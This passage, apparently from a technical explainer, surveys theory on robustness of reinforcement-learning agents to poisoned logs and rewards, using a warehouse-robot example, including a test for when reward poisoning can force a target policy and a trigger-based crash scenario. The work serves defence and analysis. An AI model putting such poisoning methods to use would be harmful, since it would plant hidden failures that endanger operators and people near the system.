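Collecting more data doesn't reduce this loss if the poison rate stays the same. The result holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner decides in advance how to collect the data. When d reaches 1/ε, no useful guarantee is possible.

The paper also gives a method that nearly matches this limit in d and ε. It estimates values backwards from the last step, using a form of regression that tolerates some false records. If the data cover every feature as evenly as possible, the remaining loss is at most of the order of H³dε. This bound grows too quickly with H to be of much practical use for long runs. With the numbers above, the formula gives 800,000, while the highest possible return is 200. Constant factors could change that number, but it shows why Liu and colleagues say that such bounds offer qualitative insight rather than usable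 certificates.

Logs rarely cover everything evenly. When coverage is less complete, the method has to know the poison rate, and the paper proves that no method can adapt to an unknown one. The guarantee is also weaker, with a loss of the order of √ε in both ordinary offline learning and learning from human preferences, according to *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024). At a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, √ε is 100 times as large as ε.

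Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the attack differently because their attacker interferes during collection, when counting changed records would be misleading. They instead take each recorded state and action, measure how far the attacker has shifted the target value there, and add up the shifts to get a total ζ. For n runs in a linear process, the extra loss is of the order of

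ζ · d / n

This matches the known lower bound. With ζ = 10, d = 20 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.02 on a scale where the highest return is 1, ignoring constant factors. The data need to cover only the behaviour of the best policy. However, the developer must know ζ, and the learner must be able to represent every value estimate that arises during training.

Like the robust planning method that discounts uncertain transitions, this one gives less weight to records that have few similar ones in the log. In a linear process, a record's uncertainty is roughly 1/√m, where m is the effective number of similar records. The weighting alone would not correct the robot's estimate for the narrow aisle. If the robot estimates that aisle separately, all 20 records lose equal weight, so their average stays the same. The protection there comes from a second feature of the method, which lowers the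 estimated value of uncertain actions. The robot would avoid the aisle because it has little data on it, even if none of its records were poisoned.

When an agent learns by acting, false records also affect which data it collects next. In 2019, Lykouris and colleagues studied attacks on both the rewards and the transitions of such agents. According to *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, their method tolerates a poison rate of at most order 1/√T, where T is the length of training. If T is a million, that is about 0.1 per cent.

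### Environments that resist false rewards

In some environments, a particular attack succeeds only if the total size of its reward changes is large, even when the learner has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear Markov decision processes. The attacker knows the environment and changes rewards during learning so that the agent adopts a particular target policy.

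An environment is attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly all episodes at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average cost per episode then shrinks towards zero. The test searches for false rewards that meet three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is better than every other action by at least some margin.
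2. The rewards for the target actions stay as they are.
3. The weights that define the rewards stay within a fixed limit.

If the largest possible margin is above zero, the environment is attackable. The attacker needs to poison data only when the agent departs from the target policy, which happens less often as the agent learns. If the largest margin is zero or less, any successful attack needs an amount of poisoning that grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

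Suppose the warehouse robot can drive at 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and the learner assumes that reward changes linearly with speed. Its estimate for 2 metres per second is always halfway between the other two, so an attacker can't make that speed look better than both. If the learner kept a separate estimate for each speed, the attacker could make 2 look best by lowering the rewards for 1 and 3. How the learner represents its choices therefore affects which attacks are possible.

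Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction on linear approximations of three simulated tasks, with 100 environments for each outcome and up to 20,000 episodes in each environment. In environments that the test classified as attackable, the agent learned the target behaviour 97 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. In those classified as robust, the attack failed to teach the agent that behaviour 88 to 93 per cent of the time.

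These predictions are good, but they apply to the approximations, with no guarantee for the original tasks. Different approximations of the same task could also give different results. A robust result covers only one target policy, so the operator would have to repeat the test for every behaviour an attacker might want. The result also covers only reward poisoning of an agent that is still learning, not poisoning of a fixed log.

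### What the budget counts

Suppose an attacker changes one reward from −1 to 10 in each of ten runs in the warehouse log. The size of this attack depends on the unit the guarantee uses to measure poisoning, as the table shows.

| Guarantee | What it counts | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Runs added or removed | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues, version for trajectories | Runs changed | 10 |
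| Liu and colleagues, version for transitions | Records changed | 10 |
| *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Share of records changed | 0.01 per cent |
| Ye and colleagues | Total shift in target values | 110 before rescaling |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Total size of reward changes | 110 before rescaling |

If the attacker raised each reward by only 0.1, the first four sizes would stay the same, but the last two would fall to 1. Counting records is therefore a suitable measure for attacks that make a few large changes, and adding up sizes is suitable for attacks that make many small ones. The last two rows only illustrate the units, since both theories assume the attacker acts while the agent or operator is still collecting data.

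In every case, the operator has to decide how large an attack to prepare for, and can't work out the right number from the log. An operator who certifies an action against ten changed runs has no guarantee against eleven. Records of who could write to the log, and when, would be better evidence for choosing this number than the log's contents.

### Average return and rare failures

Sparse poisoning is easy to handle for guarantees about average return. When the attacker can change fewer records, ε in the noise-based certificate shrinks and the guaranteed return moves closer to the return without poisoning. In the linear theory with good coverage, cutting the poison rate a hundredfold also cuts the unavoidable loss a hundredfold.

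But a small average loss can come from a few complete failures. In the earlier example, the certificate guarantees a return of 54.5 instead of 90. If each run earns either 90 or nothing, about 39 per cent of the runs could fail and the guarantee would still hold. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed return is about 89, but about 1 run in 90 could still earn nothing. An attacker who wants the robot to crash only in the cold-store aisle needs far fewer failures than that.

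Certificates for individual actions are more useful here, but average results can hide their weak points too. A policy may tolerate ten corrupted runs at a typical step and none when it has to brake. Rare situations are also the hardest to certify by voting. If the log contains only 20 records of the narrow aisle, at least 30 of the 50 policies were trained without any record of it, and their votes depend on data from other situations. The winning action's lead is therefore likely to be small in the situations where a few false records do the most harm.

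The operator can still use a small lead by having the robot count the votes at every step and stop for help whenever the lead is too small for the chosen budget. This would work even for a trigger the operator doesn't know about, since the robot only has to count votes in its current state. But it would also stop in many harmless situations that are rare in the log.

The noise-based method offers another way to limit rare failures, although Liu and colleagues don't report results for it. Their result for expected values applies to any bounded quantity, including the probability of a particular failure:

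failure rate after poisoning ≤ e^ε · (failure rate after clean training) + δ

Suppose a cleanly trained robot would hit something in 1 of 10,000 runs past a yellow sticker. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, poisoning could raise that rate to at most about 12 in 10,000. δ accounts for 10 of those 12, so a value that hardly affects the guarantee for average return is much too large for rare accidents. A developer who wanted to rule out a failure rate above one in a million would need a δ below one in a million, which would require more noise in training for the same ε.
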